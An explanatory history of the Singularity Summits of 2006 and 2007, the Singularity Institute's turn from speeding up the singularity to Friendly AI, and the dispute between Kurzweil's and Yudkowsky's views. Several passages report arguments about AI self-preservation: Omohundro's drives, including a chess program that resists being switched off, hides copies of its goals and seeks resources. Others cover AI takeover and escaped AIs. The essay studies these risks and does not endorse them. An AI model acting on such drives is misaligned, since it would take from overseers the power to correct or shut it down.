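# The Singularity Summits, Singularity University and the Singularity Institute's change of course

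## Two meanings of the singularity and the people behind them

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University, a training organisation in California, announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit from the Singularity Institute. The summit was a yearly conference on the future of technology, and the institute was a small nonprofit that worked on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Eight weeks after the announcement, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute dropped "singularity" from its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

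Both organisations took their names from the prediction that technology, above all machine intelligence, will at some point change human life beyond recognition. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called that point the singularity, and his 1993 essay on the *Technological Singularity* made the word popular. By 2005 it had more than one meaning. For the inventor Ray Kurzweil and his readers, it meant the steep end of a curve that computing had followed for a century, and they looked forward to it. For Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and co-founder of the Singularity Institute, it had come to mean a single event, the building of a machine able to improve itself, which might go very well or might kill everyone. People from both groups attended the same conference from 2006 to 2012.

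### Kurzweil's forecast

Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in September 2005. Its central idea is what he calls the law of accelerating returns, that technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps to make the next. In his account, any single technique follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau. As it flattens out, money and effort move to a successor, as happened when vacuum tubes stopped getting faster and cheaper and transistors replaced them. On one chart, the successive S-curves merge into a smooth exponential, which Kurzweil extended into the future. He expected integrated circuits to slow down by about 2020 and some other technology, most likely carbon nanotubes, to take over.

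Kurzweil derived his dates from the line. He put the computing power of a human brain at about 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much by around 2020. Because hardware alone would not make a mind, he added a second trend, in the resolution of brain scanners, which he thought would give engineers a working model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. With both, he expected them to have a computer by 2029 that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. He set the singularity at 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to be a billion times greater than that of all the human brains of 2005 combined.

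*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter critical of Kurzweil, includes one of his summaries of the idea, that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress instead of 100. A rate of progress that doubles every ten years gives roughly that figure, since ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the starting rate add up to 20,460 years of progress at the starting rate.

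Kurzweil expected people to add implants and microscopic robots to their brains a little at a time, until most of their thinking ran on machinery. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report for the magazine *Reason*, Bailey (2007) explained that in this picture AIs do not take over the world, because humans have in effect turned themselves into AIs. Kurzweil conceded that machines might escape control, but he thought they would reflect the values of the society in which they developed.

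The forecast soon reached a wide audience through The Futurist (2006), which presented it with four invited commentaries in its March–April issue. Critics mostly objected to the extrapolation. Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, argued that real growth is logistic, so a quantity at the "knee" of its curve can grow by perhaps another factor of 100. Kurzweil's chain of S-curves answers this objection only if a successor always arrives in time, which the history of computing suggests but cannot guarantee. The neuroscientist David Linden agreed that data about the brain was growing exponentially but denied that understanding was keeping pace. At least one of Kurzweil's personal forecasts has failed. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expected in 2009 that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024. This failure is stronger evidence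 against extending the curve from computing to medicine than against the curve for computing itself.

### An institute founded to speed things up

Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) on 27 July 2000. Seven months earlier, his mailing-list announcement *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) had outlined a route to the singularity through open-source AI software, with a target date of 2010. The plan itself, *The Plan to Singularity*, began with a new programming language called Flare and included founding an institute. The Institute started work on Flare in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003.

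On its early web pages the Institute gave its mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity in order to hasten its human benefits". The same sentence contained two more cautious aims: to shorten the dangerous period in which humanity's technology grows but its intelligence does not, and to make sure that whoever brought about the singularity understood what they were doing. Even so, the Institute called readers to action, telling them that few people in the world were working on this and that it needed their help.

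The hurry rested on an argument that Yudkowsky worked out in 1997 and later criticized in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He had reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth the same, so that possibility can't affect any decision and one may as well act as though life has a meaning. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to find out what it is. He concluded that the question needed a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, and that building one was the right thing to do. It might wipe out humanity, but he thought it would do so only if that were the right thing to do, or if nothing were right or wrong, in which case there was no objection to building it either. Looking back, he identified the assumption he had never written down, that any mind able to work out what is right would feel compelled to do it. If that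 were true, delay would have no safety benefit, and it would add danger, since he feared that weapons built with nanotechnology might arrive first.

Yudkowsky gave up the assumption in the Institute's first years. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) traces the change to a science-fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen without any mind behind it. He compared this effect with human intelligence and natural selection and saw that all three pushed the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called this an optimisation process. The idea doesn't specify which range. Such a system needs a model that links actions to outcomes and a ranking of the outcomes. If the ranking changes and the model doesn't, the system will steer just as competently towards a different outcome. He then looked again at the AI he had designed in 1997 and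 concluded that it would have exterminated humanity to no purpose, turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

A commenter called Roko objected under the post that many minds do not maximise anything fixed, and that nobody had shown that self-improving minds tend to become maximisers. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not maximisers. But his change of mind requires only the weaker claim that a very capable machine *could* have goals unrelated to human good, because intelligence would then not guarantee good behaviour.

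The date of the change is uncertain. Yudkowsky, recalling it about five years later, wrote that he was not sure of the year. Timelines gives 2000 to 2003, and a reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) placed a decisive realisation in late 2002. The late 2002 date fits the notice on Yudkowsky's website, where he declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete.

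### Friendly AI and existential risk

The Institute used the term "Friendly AI" for a self-improving AI whose goals are good for humans and stay that way. The term was in use from the start, and on its tax forms from 2000 to 2006 the Institute stated its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 Yudkowsky recommended friendliness as a precaution, but after he changed his mind he regarded it as the whole problem.

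Yudkowsky had two further reasons for thinking so. In a five-minute talk in 2007, he asked listeners to imagine the space of all possible minds. Humans, who share one brain design, occupy a small dot in it, and "AI" refers to everything outside that dot, so there is no general answer to what an AI would do. His second reason was that minds tend to protect their goals. Gandhi, he wrote, would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. A mind that can edit itself should likewise tend to keep the goals it already has. If so, the goals of the first machine to pass the threshold may settle the future permanently, leaving no chance to try again.

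An outcome of that kind is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The category also includes engineered plagues and asteroid strikes. By 2010 the Institute had added improving humanity's odds of surviving future technologies to its mission. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from machines that make themselves smarter.

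Outsiders took longer to notice. In April 2006 a reader named Kip Werking wrote in a comment on Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* that the Institute's people seemed far too confident of a happy ending. Michael Anissimov, the Institute's advocacy director, answered that everyone there was "horribly afraid" of a disaster. Werking replied by quoting the Institute's own web pages, including the sentence about acceleration. Tyler Emerson, the executive director, admitted that some of the site was four or five years out of date.

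Werking also asked why anyone should work towards the singularity, rather than try to delay it by even a day, if it was more likely than not to be a disaster. This question was harder, and updating the website would not answer it. Emerson answered that someone would probably build a self-improving machine sooner or later, whatever the Institute did, so the useful thing was to find out whether a safe one was possible and, if it was, to build it. That answer holds only if delay is hopeless and a small nonprofit can make a difference. Werking doubted that his own efforts could have any effect in either direction.

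### Three schools under one word

Yudkowsky (2007) tried to separate the meanings of "singularity" in a September 2007 essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools*. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim that goes considerably further.

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so people are wrong to expect about as much change in their lifetimes as in the recent past. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

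Yudkowsky called the second school, Vinge's, the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole past which an observer cannot see. Its core claim is that humans have been the cleverest beings on Earth for a hundred thousand years, and that once technology produces something cleverer, the future will differ in kind from anything in the past. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about a world run by superhuman minds, just as nobody can know where Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, will move without playing as well as it does. Yudkowsky regarded this as the original meaning of the word. The Institute itself had used it in a definition, which Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* copied out, comparing the failure of our models of the future to the failure of physics at the centre of a black hole.

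Yudkowsky himself belonged to the intelligence explosion school, which he credited to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed humans at every such activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The school's core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so using technology to improve intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process reaches superintelligence.

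The schools' core claims fit together well. If technology is accelerating, tools that improve on human intelligence will come sooner. The resulting intelligence can then improve on itself, and a world that contains it will be strange. Bailey heard Yudkowsky tell the 2007 Summit that the schools "support each other", though none implies or requires another.

The three schools contradict one another in their strong forms. Someone who extends the trend in chip performance past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 is predicting what the event horizon school considers unpredictable. That person also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after human brains stop doing the work, which the intelligence explosion school denies. The event horizon and intelligence explosion schools also contradict each other, although Yudkowsky did not spell this out in the essay. Friendly AI would be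 a pointless project if nothing could be known about a superintelligence in advance. It needs a weaker version of the chess comparison, in which a spectator cannot predict Deep Blue's next move but can predict that it will win. Designers who choose a machine's goals hope to predict the outcome in the same way, without knowing each step.

Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the three schools into "Singularity paste", and he grew more distant from Kurzweil. When the journalist John Horgan asked him in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* how his vision differed from Kurzweil's, Yudkowsky replied that AI is a software problem, so hardware trends can't predict when it will arrive. He doubted that the first superhuman minds would come from merging humans with machines. He compared this to fitting a horse with a robotic exoskeleton, which no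 one could yet do a century after the first cars, and which would still leave the horse slower than a car. He also rejected the idea that the future will be wonderful by default. By then he had stopped using the word "singularity".

### A doubling time and a chain reaction

In the accelerating change view, the basic quantity is a doubling time. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it will double twenty times in the forty years from 2005 to 2045, a gain of about a million times. As long as the trend holds, a forecaster can predict this gain without knowing how the underlying process works.

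The basic quantity in an intelligence explosion is *k*, the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. The first improvement leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*², and the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. This total levels off at 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1 and grows without limit if *k* is 1 or more.

| *k* | Total after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds | Final level |
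|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | none |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | about 137,800 | none |

The early rounds look much alike at 0.9 and 1.1, and an observer with ten rounds of data could easily mistake one for the other. This is one reason Yudkowsky distrusted graphs of past progress as a guide.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated the point with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942. In a reactor, *k* is the number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. Each time the team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod partway out, the neutron count rose and then settled at a new level, as the formula predicts for *k* below 1. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches. *k* reached 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes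 until he shut the reactor down twenty-eight minutes later.

The pile also shows that *k* alone does not determine the speed. The doubling took two minutes only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge with a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same *k*, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the corresponding question is how long one round of improvement takes. A system that rewrites its own software may improve faster than one that has to wait for a new chip factory. Bailey reported that Yudkowsky's example at the 2007 Summit was a mind running a million times faster than a human brain. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds. Two years of engineers' thought, enough for one doubling on the old curve, would take it about a minute. This is an upper bound on the pace, because experiments and factories would not speed up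 to match.

None of this establishes what *k* is for machine intelligence. Yudkowsky himself laid out the case for a fizzle. On many computing problems, each further step in performance takes exponentially more work, so a machine that works on improving itself soon gains almost nothing more. He also described a middle case, with *k* slightly above 1 and the whole world economy taking part, in which growth speeds up gradually. This is the closest of the three cases to Kurzweil's picture. For the explosive case, he cited human evolution, which did not need exponentially more selection to get from earlier hominids to modern humans. That is evidence about brains, and how far it applies to software is open to dispute.

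Later mathematics has narrowed the claim somewhat. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), capability can grow towards infinity at a definite date, a singularity in the mathematician's sense, only if the time for each round of self-improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. Suppose every round brings the same gain, the first takes a year, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into two years. If every round takes a year, growth may still be very fast, but there is no such date. The loop is no longer hypothetical, since AI systems now help to write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them.

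### Why the choice of meaning matters

In a talk at the Accelerating Change conference in September 2005, the month Kurzweil's book came out, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff from a hard one. In a soft takeoff, the passage to superhuman intelligence takes years, and people may disagree about when it began. A hard takeoff might be over in less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. Vinge listed Kurzweil's book under soft takeoffs, and he saw many reasons to be hopeful about them. He found it "very difficult to muster optimism" about a hard takeoff, which he thought plausible, even likely. It would resemble an avalanche or an earthquake more than a social change, and would quite possibly be beyond any rational planning. It might begin as a side effect of some innocent experiment or at the climax of an arms race.

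Vinge allowed for a third possibility, that nothing happens, because the usefulness of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. This is close to the fizzle that Yudkowsky later described. Vinge preferred to work on amplifying human intelligence, so that people could keep up as events accelerated. His friend Mike Gannis objected that millions of years of violent evolution had shaped humans, and that it might be safer to give great power to machines designed from scratch. Vinge accepted that the danger was real and hoped to reduce it by spreading the benefits widely.

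Vinge's degree of alarm depended mostly on speed, while Yudkowsky's depended on goals as well. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that a hard takeoff is neither necessarily bad nor inevitably good, since the result depends on what the machine is trying to do. Speed still mattered to him because it determines whether anyone can correct a mistake afterward. Kurzweil could be calm about both speed and goals because he expected a gradual transition that would produce minds descended from our own.

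The two men also disagreed about what to do about the singularity. In a June 2002 mailing-list message, *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) complained that Kurzweil cared only about predicting it and met any talk of influencing it with "blank incomprehension". This is one side's account of private conversations, but it fits their positions. Kurzweil read the date off a curve, which left little to influence, while Yudkowsky thought the future depended on the first machine's design. Yudkowsky was answering Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who thought that Kurzweil *was* influencing events by helping the public to understand what was coming and to fear it less. In 2007 the Singularity Institute made Goertzel its director of research.

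## The first Singularity Summits, 2006 and 2007

The Singularity Summit at Stanford took place in Memorial Auditorium on 13 May 2006. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both spoke, four years after Yudkowsky complained that Kurzweil had no interest in influencing the singularity. Admission was free, and the hall had about 1,800 seats. Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* quotes a blog post in which Kurzweil's publicist reported a full house and another 1,000 people on the waiting list. The second Summit was held in San Francisco on 8 and 9 September 2007.

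### Who organised the Stanford meeting

Accounts of who started the Summit differ. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a web page from after the Institute's renaming, credits MIRI, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The publicist credited Emerson, working "in conjunction with Kurzweil". Emerson's own accounts also differed. In April 2006, after Fight Aging! had called the Institute the principal driving force behind the event, he wrote in to correct the blog. He said it was a Stanford event, which the university's Symbolic Systems Program was organising and the Institute, the website KurzweilAI.net and a student group, the Stanford Transhumanist Association, were co-sponsoring. Sixteen months later, in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, the news release for the second meeting, Emerson (2007) said "I have created the summit".

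The press release of April 2006, which Yudkowsky posted to a mailing list as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (Yudkowsky, 2006), supports parts of each account. The host was the Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches students about the relationship between people and computers. The six co-sponsors were the three that Emerson had named, Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital, the biotechnology company United Therapeutics and the design studio MINE. Emerson was the first press contact, and he and Thiel moderated the day. MIRI's later version therefore fairly credits the people who did much of the work and supported it, but it leaves out the university. Emerson probably had a reason to put the university first, since in the same discussion he listed legitimacy among the things the Institute needed before it could hire gifted researchers. The 2007 news release named only the Institute as organiser.

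### Complaints before the meeting

In April 2006, Kip Werking and Emerson discussed whether the Institute was enthusiastic about the singularity or afraid of it. The exchange began with the Summit's announcement, which described the singularity as a period of very rapid and deep change, "neither utopian or dystopian". Werking replied that this was overconfident, because he thought the singularity would almost certainly be one or the other. The Institute had borrowed the description from the book by Kurzweil, its most famous speaker.

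Emerson replied that optimism about the singularity was foreign to him, and that the Institute would build a Friendly AI only if its research showed that it could. He suggested that Werking read "Friendly AI" wherever the Institute had written "singularity", a word the Institute dropped from its name almost seven years later. In the same comment he admitted that he was not confident the outcome would be good or that it would be bad, and that he disliked this answer. Werking tried the substitution on the Institute's web pages and still found no conditions in them.

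Werking thought his own efforts would make no difference. He compared working on the singularity to voting in a presidential election, which he never did because even the closest elections had not been decided by a single vote. He allowed that Bill Gates might be an exception. He also doubted that anyone knew whether it was better to hasten the singularity or delay it.

Three days before the Summit, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, complained that no speaker would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006), he criticized several of the speakers. Yudkowsky was clear about the danger, but Hibbard read him as contemptuous of regulation and wanting the Institute to build a friendly AI that would take over the world before governments could react. Hibbard thought this very unlikely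 to work. The environmental writer Bill McKibben wanted to prohibit the new technologies altogether, which Hibbard considered politically impossible, and shameful given the good they could do. Kurzweil expected AI to reflect human values because it would merge with humans. Hibbard pointed out that some humans' values had caused others great misery, and that a few radically enhanced and still competitive people could create a society most people would not want.

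Hibbard preferred a broad public movement, like those for the environment and consumer safety, with treaties to cover intelligent weapons. He wrote that the sociologist James Hughes was the obvious person to make the case. The Institute put Hughes on the programme the following year.

### The talks at Stanford

Kurzweil gave the keynote, repeating the dates in his book and adding medical forecasts. He predicted that by the late 2020s artificial blood cells would let a person sit at the bottom of a swimming pool for an hour. He also predicted that within fifteen years medicine would add a year to life expectancy every year, so people's remaining time would stop shrinking as they aged. Life expectancy was not rising at that rate by 2021.

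Kurzweil cited the Human Genome Project to listeners who found his dates too early. Dick Lepre, who attended and wrote about the day for Daily Kos, recalled that the project had finished 1 per cent of its work halfway through a fifteen-year schedule and did the other 99 per cent in the next five years, though he warned that the figures might be slightly off. The arithmetic is sound. Going from 1 per cent to 100 takes fewer than seven doublings, so a project that doubles its total every year can look hopeless at the midpoint and still finish on time. But the doublings have to continue, and Kurzweil's critics doubted that they would.

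The second speaker, Douglas Hofstadter, was one of those critics. A cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he was sceptical of the short timescales and the talk of immortality. But according to Psybertron's *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, he also worried that mainstream scientists were ignoring the core ideas and had produced no serious argument against them. Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?*, written by a member of the audience, says his best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. Hofstadter said it would be "hugely irresponsible" for scientists not to try to work out what was coming. The Institute reprinted this in its publicity for 2007, where it read as an endorsement. He was more critical elsewhere. Documenting the Coming Singularity (2010) reported his view that technology might follow an S-curve and level off, and quoted an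 interview in which he complained that everyone wanted to go faster and nobody discussed whether this was good.

McKibben spoke from Maine through a life-size 3D display. He told the people he called "immortalitists" that they should aim to live, not to live forever, and argued that people had more than they did fifty years earlier but were less happy. A blogger covering the talks live replied that nearly all the futurists he knew also cared about living now, and that McKibben was treating a correlation as a cause. The second point is fair, but the reply doesn't address McKibben's main claim. He held that a technology can work exactly as its makers intend and still not be worth having, while the other pessimists at Stanford mostly feared that things would go wrong.

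One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, spoke on existential risk. The transcript, *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (Bostrom, 2007), lists "badly programmed superintelligence" second among sudden disasters that could end humanity. He thought it was easiest to see how this might happen in a rapid takeoff but saw a threat in a slower one too, so Kurzweil's gradual picture did not rule it out. He cited estimates of the total risk from all causes by John Leslie (30 per cent over 500 years), Martin Rees (50 per cent over a century) and himself (25 per cent). He admitted that the numbers were largely guesses, and that people who believe a risk is high are more likely to write books about it.

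Bostrom also described an experiment on how badly people judge the size of a problem. Researchers asked people what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. He suspected that the same failing led people to neglect human extinction, and he told the philanthropists in the room that even a tiny reduction in the risk was worth a great deal.

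This in effect answers Werking's argument about voting. About 6.5 billion people were alive in 2006, so an effort that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save six or seven lives on average, even without counting people not yet born. This reasoning does not resolve Werking's other doubt, because multiplying by the number of lives at stake does not help if nobody knows whether an action raises or lowers the risk. Bostrom acknowledged that a promising idea may turn out to increase the risk, and he mostly recommended research, including research on Friendly AI.

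Yudkowsky's talk was called *The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion*. According to Documenting the Coming Singularity's *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007), he began by discussing what intelligence is and described an AI that had access to its own source code and could write a series of improved versions of itself. In an interview before the event, reproduced in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Smarter than thou?*, he said the result could be "very, very good" if people handled it correctly and "very, very bad" if they did not.

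Sebastian Thrun, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, said little about any of this. He described Stanley, the driverless car with which his team had won a 2005 race held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The cars had to cover 132 miles of desert track, and the teams received the route two hours before the start. In the previous race, no car had completed even a tenth of the course. Stanley was the most solid evidence of progress that anyone presented at Stanford, but it showed progress only in driving.

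Lepre found the audience "reactionary", and another blogger noticed that the most conservative speakers got the loudest applause. Both writers were on Kurzweil's side, and neither distinguished McKibben's objection to the goal from Bostrom's worry about accidents. Still, by both accounts, a full hall in Silicon Valley applauded most for the speakers who urged caution, at an event where Kurzweil was the main attraction.

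### Has growth accelerated?

The 2007 Summit was held over two days at San Francisco's Palace of Fine Arts, and admission cost $50. *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence* (Abate, 2007), published in the *San Francisco Chronicle* before the event, put expected attendance at more than 700. Bailey, reporting from the meeting, put attendance at about 600, while a speaker who was also an adviser to the Institute put it at 1,000. All three figures are well below the one for the 2006 Summit at Stanford. Thiel was master of ceremonies, and Kurzweil took part by video link.

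Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, opened the second day with evidence against general acceleration. He pointed out that global GDP had grown at a steady 1.6 per cent or so a year over the past century, and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Growth at that rate is exponential, but GDP takes about 44 years to double. If computing power doubles every two years, it increases about four-million-fold in that time.

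Kurzweil replied that his projections of accelerating progress were generally about information technology, and he argued that GDP figures miss most improvements in quality. Bailey illustrated the point about quality with computers. An Apple II with 48 kilobytes of memory cost $2,275 in 1977, and thirty years later a far more powerful iMac cost $1,149.

Kurzweil's first answer concedes a lot. It leaves his forecast for computers intact, but he needs a separate argument for each other field, such as medicine, to which he extends the curve. His second answer is a serious one, but an undercount hides acceleration only if the undercount has been growing. If statisticians had missed the same fraction of growth in every decade, the true growth rate would be higher but just as steady. An undercount also can't explain the life expectancy figures, because they aren't measured in dollars.

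Norvig had also looked for signs that AI was close to a breakthrough. Singularity News' *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007) describes how he searched Google Scholar for papers that contained both "AI" and "unlike previous". He found that researchers had been claiming novelty in much the same way since 1968, and concluded that the field was not on the verge of anything major. The search shows how researchers advertise their work, which is weak evidence of how fast the field is progressing. He did expect a big change eventually, but thought people would recognise it only in hindsight. His list of what a general AI would need, in *Google co-evolving with the Web* (Farber, 2007), included learning from large amounts of data, continuous updating and a form of logic that handles probabilities. Large language models have since advanced a long way by learning from large amounts of data, without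 any explicit logic of that kind.

Peter Voss, the founder of Adaptive A.I., expected AI much sooner, "almost certainly in less than 10 years" and quite likely in less than five. He thought it would make goods cheaper and safer and end poverty in developing countries, and he asked the audience to imagine the equivalent of 100,000 scientists with doctorates working day and night on ageing. He also proposed that everyone might have an AI assistant to guide them in moral choices. Bailey wondered whether anyone could really ignore the suggestions of an assistant so much cleverer than its owner. Ten years later, in September 2017, no such system existed.

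### Omohundro's four drives

Voss spoke directly after Stephen Omohundro, according to a list of the talks in *העתיד קרוב לליבי* (2007), a Hebrew blog post. Omohundro, a computer scientist, had drawn much darker conclusions about the same technology. He ran Self-Aware Systems, a company trying to build self-improving AI, and sat on the Institute's advisory board. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), he argued that such machines would be predictable, and that much of what one could predict about them was alarming.

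Omohundro started from the economists' model of a rational agent. The agent has a utility function, which scores possible futures by how much the agent wants them, and a set of probabilities, which represent its beliefs. For each available action, it multiplies the score of every possible result by that result's probability and adds up the products. This total is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. Omohundro acknowledged that humans do not behave like this, but he claimed that self-improving machines would come to, whatever their initial design.

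The reason he gave was that an agent would otherwise waste resources. Suppose an agent prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It will drive in a circle, burning fuel and time, and end up where it started. Omohundro called any such flaw a vulnerability. He had once watched a bird attack its reflection in a car bumper for hours, and it came back every day for a month. Natural selection removes such a flaw only if the situation keeps occurring, but a machine that can inspect its own design can look for flaws in advance and has an incentive to remove them. He then cited a theorem, developed from the work of John von Neumann and others, that an agent with no such vulnerabilities must act as if it were maximising expected utility.

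Anything an agent does takes space, time, matter and usable energy. For almost any goal, then, having more of them helps, and Omohundro derived four tendencies from this, which he called drives:

- Efficiency: the machine gets more out of the resources it has, by rewriting its software and eventually its hardware.
- Self-preservation: it avoids being switched off and guards its utility function against changes, for example by hiding copies.
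- Acquisition: it obtains more resources.
- Creativity: it looks for new ways to raise its utility.

His example was a chess program whose only goal is to win as many games as possible. It expects to win 1,000 games if it keeps running, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off before it wins any, so its expected number of wins is 900. If it can cut that chance to 1 per cent by spending resources worth 50 games, it can expect 99 per cent of 950 wins, or about 940. It will therefore resist being switched off, although nobody gave it the goal of surviving. By the same reasoning, it will try to get a spaceship, because most of the matter and energy in the universe is not on Earth.

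The danger is that the programmer need not have intended any of this. Omohundro warned that a system with only the first three drives would look to humans like an "obsessive paranoid sociopath". He thought a goal with built-in limits on resource use might help, but he expected the pressure to acquire more to remain. He was more hopeful about creativity, since it might produce things people value, such as music and poetry. He thought the critical decision was which utility function to build in, and he wanted people who were not technologists to have a say in it.

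The theorem rules out very little by itself, because an agent that enjoys driving loses nothing by going in circles. Removing flaws also uses resources, so a machine may tolerate small ones. Most of the predictions come from the further premise that more resources serve the goal, a condition Omohundro stated openly. He also allowed that a machine would not follow a drive if its goals gave it an explicit reason not to. His claim is therefore about what happens by default, but it still gives reason to doubt that a harmless goal will produce a harmless machine. Roko later objected to Yudkowsky that nobody had shown why self-improving minds should become maximisers, which was the step Omohundro had tried to fill in.

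Omohundro published the argument in 2008 as *The basic AI drives*, and the EA Forum's *Basic AI drive* connects it with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate goals.

### Rules, consciences and licences

J. Storrs Hall, a scientist and the author of a book on machine ethics, discussed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm humans. Asimov's robots had the laws wired into their circuits and did not improve themselves. Hall thought that fixed rules would fail in a world their authors could not foresee, just as Hammurabi could not have written laws against the Enron fraud. He wanted AIs to have something closer to a conscience, which people already know how to instil from raising children. Singularity News' *Revising Asimov's Three Laws* (2007) gives his replacements. A robot should understand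 as much as possible, be open source, understand economics, and keep the Boy Scout Law.

Openness was the most practical of the four. Hall's friend Robin Hanson, an economist, had remarked that people already live with superhuman psychopaths, namely corporations, and have survived. Hall thought outside audits were part of the reason, and that inspecting an AI's source code could help in the same way. He went further in his book. According to its summary, *The Age of Virtuous Machines* (Hall) argues that people have become better by becoming smarter, so AIs will become wiser and more moral than their makers. Yudkowsky had held a stronger version of this belief in 1997 but had since given it up.

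Yudkowsky shared Hall's distrust of fixed values for a different reason. He asked the audience what values the ancient Greeks might have given an AI. A machine that kept those values would have blocked a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights.

Hughes accepted that human-level AI was likely and dangerous, but he doubted the Institute's remedy. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007), he argued that a machine mind would be too alien for anyone to design its feelings reliably. His family had fed a gecko for ten years without feeling that they had communicated with it, even though geckos and humans share ancestors. He also expected a friendly machine's motives to drift, because it could edit them. Hall likewise assumed that an AI could rewrite its rules. Omohundro had argued nearly the opposite, that an AI would defend its utility function above almost everything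 else, much as Gandhi refuses the pill in Yudkowsky's example. If Hughes was right, no design was safe without continued outside control.

Hughes therefore wanted public institutions. He said governments and security firms should build systems to detect AIs that emerge or escape on the internet. As a warning, he cited the Storm worm, which was then attacking researchers who tried to study it. He put the number of infected machines at up to two million. Bailey's report says over 50 million, but Bailey may have confused this with the 56 million infected messages that Hughes also mentioned. Hughes suggested licences for dangerous capabilities, like those for drivers, and government ownership of the most powerful systems, as with nuclear weapons. He conceded that the police would probably need AIs of their own, and that humans might be unable to control them. Bailey objected that governments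 can behave psychopathically too, and that no ban could stop secret projects for ever. He concluded that everyone should hope the Institute got there first, a plan Hibbard had found implausible.

Hughes also criticized the audience from the Institute's own stage. He said that people who believed in the singularity would admit it might be a catastrophe and still want to go "full speed ahead". He attributed this to a religious expectation of salvation, in which a few programmers would solve all the world's problems. Werking had noticed the same tension in the Institute's web pages a year earlier.

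### A programme with room for both

The organisers had planned for such disagreement from the start. In the 2006 press release, Todd Davies of the Symbolic Systems Program said that some people worked to hasten the singularity while others thought it unlikely or dangerous. The release listed a question for each speaker instead of a thesis. In 2007 Voss and Omohundro shared a panel after their talks, and Kurzweil held a discussion with Hughes, Yudkowsky and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Nanotech Institute.

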